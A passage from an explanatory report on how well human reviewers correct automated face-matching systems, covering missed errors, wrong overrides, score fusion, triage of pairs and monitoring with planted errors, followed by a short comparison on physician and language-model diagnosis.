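| 2b | The answer, with accuracy undisclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 2b | The same, from a poor system | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | The answer, wrong only on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 3 | The answer, wrong only on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

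The control groups' accuracy changed by about one point at most, so practice does not explain the gains. Each accurate system helped people, but they would have done even better by copying its answers.

In experiment 1a, people who saw the system's answer were less accurate on the pairs it got wrong than people working alone, by 5 points on match pairs and 15 on mismatch pairs. But the system made only two errors in each half of the test, so most of the gap between these participants' 83.5% accuracy and the system's 97.6% must have come from cases where they overruled its correct answers.

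The poor system did not make participants less accurate, even in experiment 2b, where they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can roughly judge a system's quality as they use it. Comparing reviewers only with the system can also mislead, because people reviewing the poor system scored about 20 points higher than it did but no higher than they would have without it.

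### When the machine's errors are easy for people

Experiment 3 gave reviewers their best chance of catching the system's errors. The system was wrong on eight of the 84 pairs in each half, four matches and four mismatches. For one group, these errors fell on the pairs that people in the earlier experiments had found easiest. Judging alone, those people had been right at least 89% of the time, and 96% on average. Carragher and Hancock expected this group to outperform the system, because the reviewers would surely notice its errors and could rely on it for the other pairs.

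If they had corrected the system's errors as often as people do alone, and accepted its other 76 answers, they would have scored

(76 + 8 × 0.957) / 84 = 99.6%

They scored 82.9% (95% confidence interval about 79% to 86%), which is higher than the 75.3% they scored alone but well below the system's 90.5%.

The system got 76 pairs right, and the average participant got 69.6. The average participant therefore changed 6.4 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For example, someone who corrected six of the system's eight errors would have had to override about 12 correct answers to get that score.

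Carragher and Hancock also report that people did worse on these eight pairs when the system gave a wrong answer than when it gave none. The average participant therefore corrected at most 7.7 of the system's errors, the number people get right alone, and overrode between 6.4 and 14 of its correct answers. These wrong overrides account for at least 45%, and possibly nearly all, of the 14 pairs by which the group fell short of ideal use.

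The other group saw a system that was wrong on the pairs people find hardest. People working alone had been right on only about 45% of these pairs, so ideal use of the system would have given a score of 94.7%. This group scored 83.1%, almost the same as the group with easy errors. Making the errors much easier to spot raised the achievable score by five points but did not improve the actual score.

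Obvious mistakes may make people distrust a system's other answers too. If so, the group shown easy errors could have corrected more of the system's mistakes but also overridden more of its correct answers, and the two effects would have cancelled out. The published averages are consistent with this, but the experiment did not test it.

### Separating missed errors from wrong overrides

Two later experiments allow a closer estimate of the split. Carragher and colleagues tested 160 people in the United States with a system that was 95% accurate. Each person judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the system's answers, two of which were wrong. Across participants who said they trusted the system and those who said they did not, people were right on 78% of the pairs the system got wrong when they judged alone, and on 56% when they saw its wrong answer.

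With the system's help, the average participant made about 3.5 mistakes, failing to correct 0.9 system errors and overriding 2.6 correct answers. Ideal use would have left about 0.4 mistakes, so wrong overrides caused about 85% of the excess mistakes and missed corrections caused the rest.

Hua and colleagues showed 129 participants 78 difficult pairs of photographs, each for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a system that was 92.3% accurate, and answered again. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times when the system was correct, and from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times when it was wrong. On the system's errors, participants' accuracy fell by 31% to 45%, depending on the viewing time. Together, these figures imply that participants were right on about 45% of the system's errors before seeing its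 answer and about 27% afterwards.

| Experiment | System alone | People with the answer | Ideal use | Catch rate, alone | Catch rate, answer shown | Wrong override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, easy errors | 90.5% | 82.9% | 99.6% | 96% | below 96% | 8% to 18% |
| Carragher and Hancock, hard errors | 90.5% | 83.1% | 94.7% | 45% | below 45% | 8% to 13% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0% | 91.3% | 98.9% | 78% | 56% | 7% |
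| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | 78.9% | about 96% | about 45% | about 27% | about 17% |

These catch rates come from few distinct errors: 16 pairs of each kind in experiment 3, four in the 2024 study and six in the study of time pressure. A different set of errors could give quite different rates. The rates of wrong overrides come from many more pairs, so they are more reliable.

A reviewer who caught errors and wrongly overrode correct answers at the same rates as the 2024 participants would improve a system's accuracy only if the system was wrong on more than about 11% of such pairs. Leading models make far fewer errors than that. But psychologists choose difficult pairs for these tests, and people would override fewer correct answers on ordinary passport photographs, so the 7% wrong override rate does not apply directly to border checks.

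### Why people give way on the wrong pairs

In Hua and colleagues' data, people were bad at choosing when to switch to the system's answer. When they had disagreed with the system, they switched about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if they were right. The system was right in most of these disagreements, so to outperform it, people would have had to keep their own answer about nine times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. They kept it only about 1.2 times as often. They could not look at the photographs again before deciding, as a reviewer at work normally could.

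People seem to decide whether to switch their answer according to how sure they feel. In the same experiment, they switched on about 30% of pairs when they were guessing and on 7% when they felt certain. These rates were nearly the same whether the system was right or wrong. Carragher and Hancock found that a correct answer from the system helped people most on the pairs they had found hardest. Wrong answers also did more harm on hard pairs than on easy ones.

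For most pairs, reviewers can reasonably defer to an accurate machine when they are unsure, because it is usually right even about hard pairs. But people and machines tend to do worse on the same pairs, so reviewers tend to be least sure about the pairs the machine gets wrong, and deferring leaves those errors uncorrected.

In their experiments on decision support, Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty. They made one set of 30 pairs from those earlier participants had been fairly unsure about, and a harder set from those that had left them most uncertain. New participants answered, saw a suggestion from a machine that was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time, and could then change their answer. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy of 20 people before and after they saw the suggestion.

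| Machine's accuracy | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On the hard pairs, the machine that was nearly always wrong lowered people's accuracy by 16 points, while the one that was nearly always right raised it by 7. Anyone who noticed how often the first machine was wrong could have scored 95% by doing the opposite of what it suggested. In a survey afterwards, people who worked on the normal pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful, but people who worked on the hard pairs saw little difference.

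This qualifies the reassuring result for the poor system in Carragher and Hancock's study. People may be able to spot a failing machine when they can solve enough pairs themselves, but not when the pairs are too hard for them to check its answers. With 20 people in each group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, though a fall of 16 points is large.

The team also tried machines whose accuracy changed during the session. On the normal pairs, a machine that went from 95% to 50% to 5% accuracy lowered participants' accuracy by four points when they had no warning, and by one point when a message announced each change. The difference is too small to establish that warnings work, but it suggests that people who had learned to rely on a model might not notice if a software update made it worse.

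### Trust and time pressure

People who trusted the system gained more accuracy from using it but were less likely to catch its errors. Before seeing the system's answers in the test, 130 of the 160 participants in the 2024 study said they trusted it to help them, and 30 said they did not. Those who trusted it typically gained 10 points of accuracy, and the others 6. But on the pairs the system got wrong, the trusting group were right 53% of the time and the others 67%, although the two groups had been equally good at those pairs when judging alone.

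Overall accuracy doesn't measure how well reviewers catch the system's errors. If the system makes two errors in 40 pairs, a reviewer who accepts every answer scores 95%, higher than most participants, but corrects neither error. An agency that trained its staff to trust the system more would probably see fewer mistakes overall, but its staff would catch fewer of the system's errors. The agency would do better to test whether reviewers catch enough errors to justify keeping them in that role.

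Telling people the system's accuracy has not solved the problem. It made no significant difference in Carragher and Hancock's second pair of experiments. Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that a system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. It was the same system each time, and it was right about 93% of the time. The students were somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers from the "95%" system and to reject right ones from the "70%" system, but these differences could have been due to chance.

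People also do not plan to follow the system as closely as its accuracy would justify. In the 2024 study, participants knew the system was right 95% of the time, yet on average they expected to score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 participants expected to do better than the system.

Time pressure made people rely more on the system, mainly because they were less accurate on their own when rushed. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answer on 18% of pairs when they saw the faces for two seconds and on 15% when they saw them for ten. The system's help narrowed the gap in final accuracy to 2.2 percentage points, with 77.6% at two seconds and 79.8% at ten.

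The hurried participants did not abandon significantly more of their correct judgments when the system was wrong. However, there were only two system errors at each viewing time, and accuracy on them fell by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of time pressure on the catch rate. An earlier version with easier pairs found no significant effects.

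### Whether a similarity score helps

A similarity score could help reviewers choose which answers to question, because a model's errors tend to have scores near its threshold. Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards answering "same", and recommended showing the score.

The evidence that scores improve accuracy is weaker. Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit in experiment 1b, although the system's two errors had the scores closest to the threshold, at 0.45 and 0.55. Kokje and colleagues' third experiment showed 75 people a match or mismatch verdict on every pair and added the score on half the pairs. Accuracy rose by about one point with the score, entirely because people accepted more of the system's correct answers. They caught slightly fewer of its errors, though that difference could be due to chance. They also felt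 surer of their decisions when they saw the score.

The two findings may be compatible, because the studies displayed the score differently. Mueller and colleagues showed it instead of a verdict, so people had to interpret it. Kokje and colleagues showed it beside a verdict, and they suggest that this mostly makes the verdict more convincing. No experiment has yet compared the two displays directly on a model's real errors, so an agency that wants to show scores should test both with its own staff.

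### People who did better than the machine

In the 2024 study, 37 of the 160 participants scored higher than the system's 95%, and 15 of those got every pair right. Another 37 scored exactly 95%, but only eight of them accepted all of the system's answers. Eight others corrected both of the system's errors but overrode two of its correct answers.

Luck explains part of this. If everyone had the same 56% catch rate and 7% wrong override rate, about 18 of the 160 would have beaten the system by chance and about three would have scored 100%. The real numbers were two and five times as high, respectively, so some people probably were better reviewers than others. But an agency could not reliably identify the better reviewers from a test with two system errors. The three people who scored 100% when judging alone scored 92.5%, 95% and 97.5% with the system's help.

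The participants who beat the system had averaged about 86% alone, compared with 79% for those who did worse than it. People who trusted the system more also tended to score higher with its help. Carragher and colleagues conclude that good reviewers may need to be both skilled at matching faces and willing to rely on the machine. This seems plausible, but confirming it would require testing the same people again.

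Kokje and colleagues' first experiment shows why a count of people who beat the machine can mislead. Of the 94 students, 30 scored higher than the system when they saw its answers and believed it was 95% accurate, and 30 also did so with no help. The number rose to 40 when they saw answers from a system of unknown accuracy, which may be a real benefit. But most of the students who outperformed the machine could apparently have done so without seeing its answers. If so, asking them to judge alone might have been a better use of their skill.

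### How far these results apply to working officers

The first objection is that the participants were amateurs. Carragher and Hancock and the later teams recruited students and members of the public, whereas most people who use face recognition at work have at least some practice. But passport officers in Sydney did no better than the general population on a standard test, so this difference matters less for the matching itself than it might seem. Specialist examiners do better, and they might keep more of their correct judgments.

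None of these experiments shows whether practice improves how reviewers use a machine's answers. The nearest evidence comes from the Australian test of candidate lists, in which officers who reviewed such lists at work did about as well as students. The software in that test offered possible faces without indicating whether any of them was the applicant, so the test does not show whether officers would defer to a definite verdict. Both Hua and colleagues and Kokje and colleagues call for experiments with professional users.

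The sessions were also short, averaging about 10 to 22 minutes in the studies that reported a time. Longer experience would probably reduce wrong overrides, because people come to trust a system that is usually right. In the 2024 study, 14 of the 30 people who had distrusted the system said after a single session that it had helped them. But that trust also makes people accept more of the system's errors, as Fysh and Bindemann's students did after 140 pairs without a wrong label. Experience may well make the team more accurate overall without making the reviewer better at catching the system's errors.

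A stronger objection is that researchers planted most of the errors, but the general pattern also appears with a network's own errors. Kokje and colleagues used the actual answers of Facenet, an openly available network, which got 14 of their pairs wrong. Participants were about 19 points less accurate on pairs Facenet got wrong in the first experiment and 29 points less accurate in the third, and the average participant still did worse than Facenet alone. In the 2024 study, two of the four errors were the network's own.

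Using real errors creates a different problem because everyone who sees the machine's answer on those pairs sees a wrong one. Part of the 19-point gap must reflect harder pairs. Unfamiliarity with the faces may also have contributed, since 11 of Facenet's 14 errors involved Arab faces and 88% of the students in the first experiment were White. The students judged a quarter of the pairs without help, so comparing their judgments of the same 14 pairs with and without the machine's answer would separate the effect of seeing a wrong answer from these other effects.

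None of the simulated systems made the absurd mistakes that people most expect a human check to catch, such as matching a man to a woman's passport. Carragher and Hancock included two obviously mismatched pairs of famous faces as attention checks, and two later studies by the same group used similar pairs, but the system gave no answer on them. Reviewers might catch nearly all such errors even with "same" on the screen. Experiment 3 gives some reason for doubt, since people lost accuracy on pairs that almost everyone gets right. An agency that keeps reviewers mainly to catch gross errors should test them on such errors.

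The participants also had little to lose. Kokje and colleagues point out that a mistake in an experiment harms nobody, and cite early evidence from other tasks that people rely less on wrong advice when they have a reason to be careful. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues did offer a 30% bonus to anyone who got more than 80% of the pairs right, but it was worth only about 30 cents and rewarded overall accuracy instead of catching errors. Participants could have earned it by copying the machine that was 95% accurate, yet those who used that machine averaged only 80% on the normal pairs and 65% on the hard ones.

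An officer who might admit an impostor has far stronger reasons to look carefully. But the officer may also have a queue of travellers, a target for processing them and colleagues who notice every needless delay. A test that used known cases in the officer's ordinary work could show whether these pressures outweigh the reasons for care.

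## Choosing when to ask a person and how to combine the two answers

A person who sees an accurate machine's answer before deciding usually decides less accurately than the machine. An agency can instead average separate ratings from the person and the machine, send only some face pairs to a person, or let the machine decide alone.

### What speaks for each arrangement

If a person decides last, an identifiable officer is responsible for the decision and can deal with breakdowns, but neither advantage improves the officer's judgment of faces. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed Carragher and Hancock's five experiments in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, comparing the assisted participants with statistical models of collaboration. These models set a stricter standard than the performance of people working alone, but a reasonable one, because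 an agency that can collect two answers can also combine them by formula.

Averaging the two ratings is called fusion. The person never sees the machine's rating, so they cannot defer to it, and a formula sets how much each rating counts. The drawback is that no officer makes the final decision, so the agency has to answer for the formula. The agency should keep both ratings on file so that anyone hearing an appeal can see whether the two ratings differed.

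Sending only some pairs to a person saves staff time and can focus that time on the pairs the machine is most likely to get wrong, but nobody checks the rest.

Letting the machine decide alone is cheapest, and it is also most accurate if reviewers would add more errors than they remove. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a person should be involved at all when always following the machine would give better results. Those reasons often apply. European data protection law generally forbids basing decisions that seriously affect someone solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

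An appeal is worth most if whoever hears it has evidence the machine lacked, such as the bank records that cleared Angela Lipps.

### The historical case for fusion

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 184 people and four neural networks. The people included students, 57 forensic examiners (who compare faces for use in court) and 13 super-recognisers (who have exceptional natural ability). The examiners had three months and could use their usual tools. Everyone rated each pair from −3, strong support for "different", to +3, strong support for "same". The team rescaled each network's similarity scores to the same range and averaged them with each person's ratings.

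The median AUC was 0.68 for students, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.93 for examiners. The networks' AUCs ranged from 0.68 for a 2015 network to 0.96 for the best from 2017. Averaging one examiner with the best network gave a median AUC of 1.0 and did better than averaging two examiners. Averaging an examiner with the 2015 network was no better than using the examiner alone.

This result was a major reason fusion looked promising, but it comes from a very small test. With 12 match pairs and 8 mismatch pairs, the AUC depends on 96 comparisons between a match and a mismatch. The best network got 92 of them right, so adding an examiner could correct at most four, and a single badly scored pair could account for all four.

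### Why accuracy and overlap both matter

We can use a simple model to see when averaging helps. Suppose each judge's rating is a signal plus normally distributed noise, with the same spread for match and mismatch pairs. We scale the ratings so that each judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each judge's sensitivity, d1 for the first and d2 for the second, is then how much higher that judge's ratings are on average for match pairs than for mismatch pairs.

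Adding the two ratings gives a separation of d1 + d2. The noise in the sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' noise. The noise includes anything that makes a particular pair look misleadingly alike or different, so ρ is high when the same pairs mislead both judges. Dividing the separation by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the sum. The average has the same sensitivity, because halving every rating halves the separation and the noise alike:

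(d1 + d2) / √(2(1 + ρ))

If the first judge is the better one, averaging improves on that judge only when

d2/d1 > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

The weaker judge needs at least 41% of the better judge's sensitivity if their noise is independent (ρ = 0), and at least 73% if ρ = 0.5. The formula also explains why the 2015 network did not help the examiners. Its AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.66, only 32% of the median examiner's 2.09.

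Equal weights are not the best choice when one judge is much better. The best weights are proportional to d1 − ρ·d2 for the first judge and d2 − ρ·d1 for the second, and they give a sensitivity of

√((d1² + d2² − 2ρ·d1·d2) / (1 − ρ²))

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) derives an equivalent expression for a person and a machine. The table applies both formulas to a machine with a sensitivity of 4 and a person with a sensitivity of 2. If neither is biased towards one answer, the machine alone errs on 2.3% of pairs and the person alone on 16%.

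| Correlation of noise | Errors, equal weights | Errors, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 2.3% |

In the last row, the best weight for the officer's rating is zero. At any higher correlation it would be negative, so the combined score would fall as the officer became more confident that a traveller was genuine. Subtracting the officer's rating makes mathematical sense because it cancels some of the noise it shares with the model's score, but an agency could hardly defend this to the traveller.

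The best weights also depend on quantities the agency has to estimate, including the correlation. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a way to learn these quantities from past cases. The estimates could be poor if those cases include few machine errors.

Steyvers and colleagues measured such correlations in a different task, in which 145 people and five kinds of neural network labelled distorted pictures of animals and objects. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. If two judges are equally accurate, averaging their answers raises sensitivity by 20% at a correlation of 0.4 but only 8% at 0.7. This difference could be why the best network helped an examiner more than a second examiner did.

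Adding a second machine sometimes helps more than adding a person, though. The machine in the table has a sensitivity of 4. Adding a second machine of equal accuracy, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two, would raise that to 4.34. Adding the person instead, with a correlation of 0.4, would lower it to 3.59 with equal weights and raise it only to 4.02 with the best weights.

### How close the person and the machine must be

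Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, propose a "proximal accuracy rule" of combining two judges only when their accuracy is similar. They tested it on existing data from two sets of photographs. One had 84 pairs, rated by 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. The other was the 20-pair test from 2018. The team averaged each person's ratings with one machine's scores and measured the benefit as the combined AUC minus the better partner's AUC.

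| | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the network | 2015 | 2017 |
| AUC, machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Correlation between accuracy gap and benefit | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Limit on the gap | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Mean AUC, everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Mean AUC, only people within the limit averaged | 0.969 | 0.975 |

On the 84-pair test, a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve a machine with an AUC of 0.947. When the team averaged everyone with the machine regardless of ability, 24.7% of the pairings (18 of 73) did worse than the machine alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. On the 20-pair test, averaging everyone lowered the mean below the machine's. Using the machine's answer alone for people beyond the limit avoided most of this harm.

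The correlation of −0.90 may not hold generally, because each test used only one machine. Since its accuracy was fixed, the gap mostly reflected how accurate the person was, and the correlation mainly shows that less accurate people pull the average down further. The team also chose each limit to give the best results on the same people and pairs they then used to measure the benefit, so new reviewers would probably gain somewhat less.

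The averaging formula suggests that one limit is twice the other because the noise correlations differ. When the AUCs are converted to sensitivities, a reviewer at the limit had 65% of the machine's sensitivity on the 84-pair test and 43% on the 20-pair test. These ratios imply noise correlations of about 0.37 and 0.02. The conversion is rough, particularly for a test of 20 pairs, but it shows that an agency cannot adopt either limit as a constant. The machine's accuracy also depends heavily on the photographs. The same 2015 network design scored 0.947 on the 84-pair test and 0.68 on the 20-pair test.

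### What is left to gain with current machines

Newer networks made no errors on the tests used by Carragher and Hancock and by Mueller and colleagues. Averaging a network's answers with a reviewer's cannot improve a perfect score, and a weak reviewer could lower it.

The permitted gap also shrinks as the machine gets closer to perfect. For a machine with an AUC of 0.999 and a noise correlation of 0.4, the formula requires a reviewer with an AUC of about 0.98. Most of the examiners in the 2018 study scored lower than that, although the pairs they judged were very difficult.

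For ordinary border photographs, the gap between officers and the best model is probably too large for equal weighting to work. The best model in NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs misses 0.14% of match pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, a sensitivity of about 7.7. The Sydney passport officers had a sensitivity of 2.6, or 34% of that, so averaging the two answers would be less accurate than using the machine alone, even if the officers' noise were independent of the machine's. With independent noise and the best weights, adding an officer would raise the machine's sensitivity by about 5%. These figures overstate the gap, because the officers' mismatch pairs were chosen look-alikes and most of NIST's were easier. The bell curve assumed in these calculations may also fit poorly at such low error rates.

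*Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* argues informally that as machines learn from more of the information people use, their predictions become more accurate and more correlated with people's, so a person can add less in typical cases. People may still help in atypical cases, where past data are a poor guide. A new kind of forged photograph might be one such case. An agency with a leading model should therefore identify the small number of unusual or poor-quality pairs and look there for gains from human review.

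### Sending only some pairs to a person

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) finds something similar in other kinds of work. People can correct an AI in relatively few cases, and the difficulty is identifying them. The AI's own confidence can help identify them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI was more accurate overall, but on the cases sent to people because the AI was unsure, people were right 71% of the time and the AI was right 61% of the time.

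Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues simulated a face-matching review that started with pairs on which their two networks disagreed or whose similarity scores were close to the threshold. With 10% of the work of a full review, this ordering corrected 148 errors, 98 on mismatch pairs and 50 on match pairs. The same amount of review without the ordering corrected 27. A full review would have corrected between 259 and 286, so the ordered review made just over half of the possible corrections.

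"Cost" here means the number of human annotations as a share of the 5,460 pairs, so a 10% cost is 546 annotations. Each annotation appears to be the joint verdict of a panel of three. A random tenth of the pairs would contain about 36 of the networks' errors, and panels that corrected three-quarters of them would fix 27, which matches the reported number. If each annotation did come from three people, the 546 annotations required 1,638 individual judgments. The measure leaves out the expense of running a second network and the delay to people whose photographs go to review.

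The benefit may also be smaller in practice. Judging by the starting accuracy of 93.5%, the simulation counted nearly every disagreement between the networks as a machine error, although averaging their scores would have given the right answer in some of those cases.

Disagreement between the two networks cannot flag the 137 pairs that both got wrong. Some would still reach a person because their scores were near the threshold. If both networks were confidently wrong, the pair would go to the back of the queue, and an agency that reviewed only the first tenth of it would never show that pair to anyone. An impostor who closely resembles the passport's owner could easily produce such a pair.

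The method is efficient partly because it leaves out such pairs, many of which people also find hard. To find out how common they are, the agency should also send people a random sample of confident, undisputed answers. But if 0.2% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about two errors, so the agency will also need tests with known answers.

### Showing the machine's answer later

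Another option is to show a person every pair but delay the machine's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using a network that was right on 92.5% of pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the network's answer automatically on half of the pairs and could request it on the others, which they did 27% of the time. They tended to follow the answers they requested, whether right or wrong. When they did not ask, they did better on pairs the network got wrong and worse on pairs it got right. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, and offering a similarity score on request did not help.

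In a later experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the network's answer only if it differed from theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the network was wrong, and 41% of the time when they were wrong and the network was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice.

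That describes how people responded to the advice they saw. The final answers across all pairs, calculated from the published shares, show a different trade-off.

| | Answer shown from the start | Answer shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 72% | 62% |
| Wrong override rate | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The catch rate was lower with delayed advice because people made the same mistake as the network on 26% of its errors. On those pairs, 1.9% of the total, they saw no advice and had no reason to reconsider. The wrong override rate was also lower because people who had disagreed with a correct network answer switched to it more than half the time. The difference in final accuracy could be due to chance, and the catch rates come from only nine network errors.

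Asking for an independent answer first also shows the agency where to look further. People's first answers disagreed with the network on about 15% of pairs, and those pairs included 74% of its errors. An agency could send those pairs to a second reviewer or ask the traveller for another document, instead of asking the same person to think again. This becomes less efficient with a better model. If the machine erred on only 0.2% of pairs and the reviewers stayed the same, about one disagreement in 70 would be a machine error.

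### Choosing the reviewers

Because a reviewer has to come reasonably close to the machine's accuracy, selecting good reviewers matters more as machines improve. Adding more untrained people is a poor substitute for selecting good reviewers. In the 2018 study, averaging the judgments of ten students gave a median AUC of 0.88, below the 0.93 of a single examiner. Averaging those of three super-recognisers or four examiners gave a median of 1.0. But every group of specialists included someone who scored below the median student, so a job title doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes tests that use face recognition software to find look-alikes for the mismatch pairs. Such tests suit an agency whose reviewers will see the same kind of look-alike at work.

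Specialists also differ in how they express confidence. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered towards high confidence. In a plain average, a reviewer who uses the ends of the scale has more influence, even if others are more accurate, so an agency should put its reviewers' ratings on a common scale before averaging them.

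A 2018 European forensic proficiency test shows the value of mixing experts and the danger of confident errors. Sixteen forensic examiners took the test of 20 difficult comparisons, and researchers also gave it to 37 super-recognisers, 106 novices and ten openly available networks. The examiners had a mean AUC of 0.91, the super-recognisers and the networks 0.88, and the novices 0.76. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident "same person" answers. The examiners made no such errors, but they spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, against 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers.

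When the researchers averaged the ratings of two or three judges, mixtures of people and networks almost always did better than groups of only people or only networks. One likely reason is that people and networks ranked the mismatch pairs by similarity in somewhat opposite orders. But the test had only seven mismatch pairs, and larger tests have found that people and networks tend to do poorly on the same ones. The researchers also reported results for the networks that did best on these 20 pairs, so an agency should expect smaller gains from a network chosen in advance.

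The mixture makes most sense for serious cases where there is time to be careful. An agency could have super-recognisers screen a candidate list quickly and pass likely matches to an examiner who hasn't been told what they decided. At a passport gate, there is no time for an 8.7-hour test, or even for a few minutes of expert comparison on most travellers.

### A procedure for deciding

An agency can work through the choices in this order, using its own model, threshold, photographs and staff.

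1. Have reviewers judge the machine's errors, mixed with correct answers, without seeing its decisions. If they are usually wrong on the errors, let the machine decide and spend the staff time on other evidence, such as documents and fingerprints.
2. If reviewers are often right, check whether those errors have scores near the threshold or are pairs on which a second model disagrees. If so, send those pairs to people, along with a random sample of the rest.
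3. On the pairs sent to people, collect each reviewer's rating before showing the machine's answer. Fit the weights on one set of pairs, then compare the combined answer with the machine alone on a different set. Use the formula only if it does better.
4. Let a reviewer decide last only if a test with the machine's answer on screen shows that the errors corrected outweigh the correct answers spoiled.
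5. Whichever arrangement wins, give people a way to contest the result before someone who has other evidence and the authority to reverse it.

If the machine alone does best but the law requires a reviewer, the agency should not count the review as protection against false matches.

### Signs that a check is failing

The most direct way to monitor human reviewers is to plant errors with known answers in their ordinary work. Kokje and colleagues used a simple version of this, showing participants a man's face and a woman's face with the machine's answer "match". Of the 248 people who completed the three experiments, they excluded only two for failing more than one of these trials. People evidently can reject an obvious error even with the wrong answer on the screen, although such a pair may look like a test.

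Almost every reviewer would pass a monitoring programme made up of such pairs. The planted errors should include the model's real false matches and the look-alikes from its searches, and the agency should mix correct answers in with them.

A small number of planted errors can be enough to detect a serious problem. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average will miss eight or more of 20 planted errors only about 3% of the time, so eight misses justify a closer look. If the agency monitors hundreds of people, it should expect a few false alarms.

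Planting errors also makes mismatches more common, which may make reviewers more likely to answer "different". If the agency plants errors permanently, the measured catch rate should be realistic because reviewers always work under those conditions. If it plants them for only one week a year, reviewers may miss more impostors during the other 51 weeks.

Ordinary records also show how often reviewers overrule the machine. If a reviewer disagrees with the machine on 15% of pairs when judging alone but almost never overrules it at work, they are probably following it. If the machine errs on 0.2% of pairs and a reviewer overrules it on 2%, at least nine in ten of those overrides are wrong. An agency should repeat the planted tests after every software update.

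## Running the same test on medical diagnosis

Most of the people in the face matching experiments were amateurs. Medical researchers have run similar tests on trained professionals, and in breast screening they have followed over 100,000 women to find out which cancers the readers missed.

### Whether physicians and AI miss the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five large language models on 2,133 written patient cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses. Physicians and models answered separately.

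The physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases. When a model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, an individual physician named it only 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The model with the fewest misses missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases. That model and an individual physician both missed it in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. Groups of five physicians named 55% to 65% of the diagnoses that a model missed.

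Adding one physician's answer improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. To combine the answers, software translated all the diagnoses into standard codes. Each diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of its source. For example, if a model lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, and a physician lists heart failure first and pulmonary embolism second, then with equal weights pulmonary embolism wins with 1.5 points, against 1 for heart failure and 0.5 for pneumonia.

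This works because physicians and models tend to make different wrong diagnoses, so points for the right answer add up while points for wrong ones are scattered. Two models are more likely than a physician and a model to make the same wrong diagnosis. Face matching has only two possible answers, so a person and a machine who are both wrong always agree. In diagnosis, they will often disagree even when both are wrong, and that disagreement can prompt someone to look again.

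The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over simple ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper bound. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also well behind current ones.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for newer systems. On 150 primary care cases, a medical AI called Doctorina put the reference diagnosis first in 82%, compared with 57% for physicians. Doctorina and four other AI systems all failed on the same eight cases, and every physician also failed on seven of those, so a physician's check would have been almost useless on these cases. Eight is a very small sample, and selecting cases that every AI system failed on picks out the hardest ones. Some of the reference diagnoses could also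 be wrong or debatable.

A hospital needs this comparison for its own patients and staff. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that before adopting a language model, hospitals count the cases that only the clinician got wrong, only the model got wrong, both got wrong and neither got wrong. They know of no hospital using a language model that has published these four counts.

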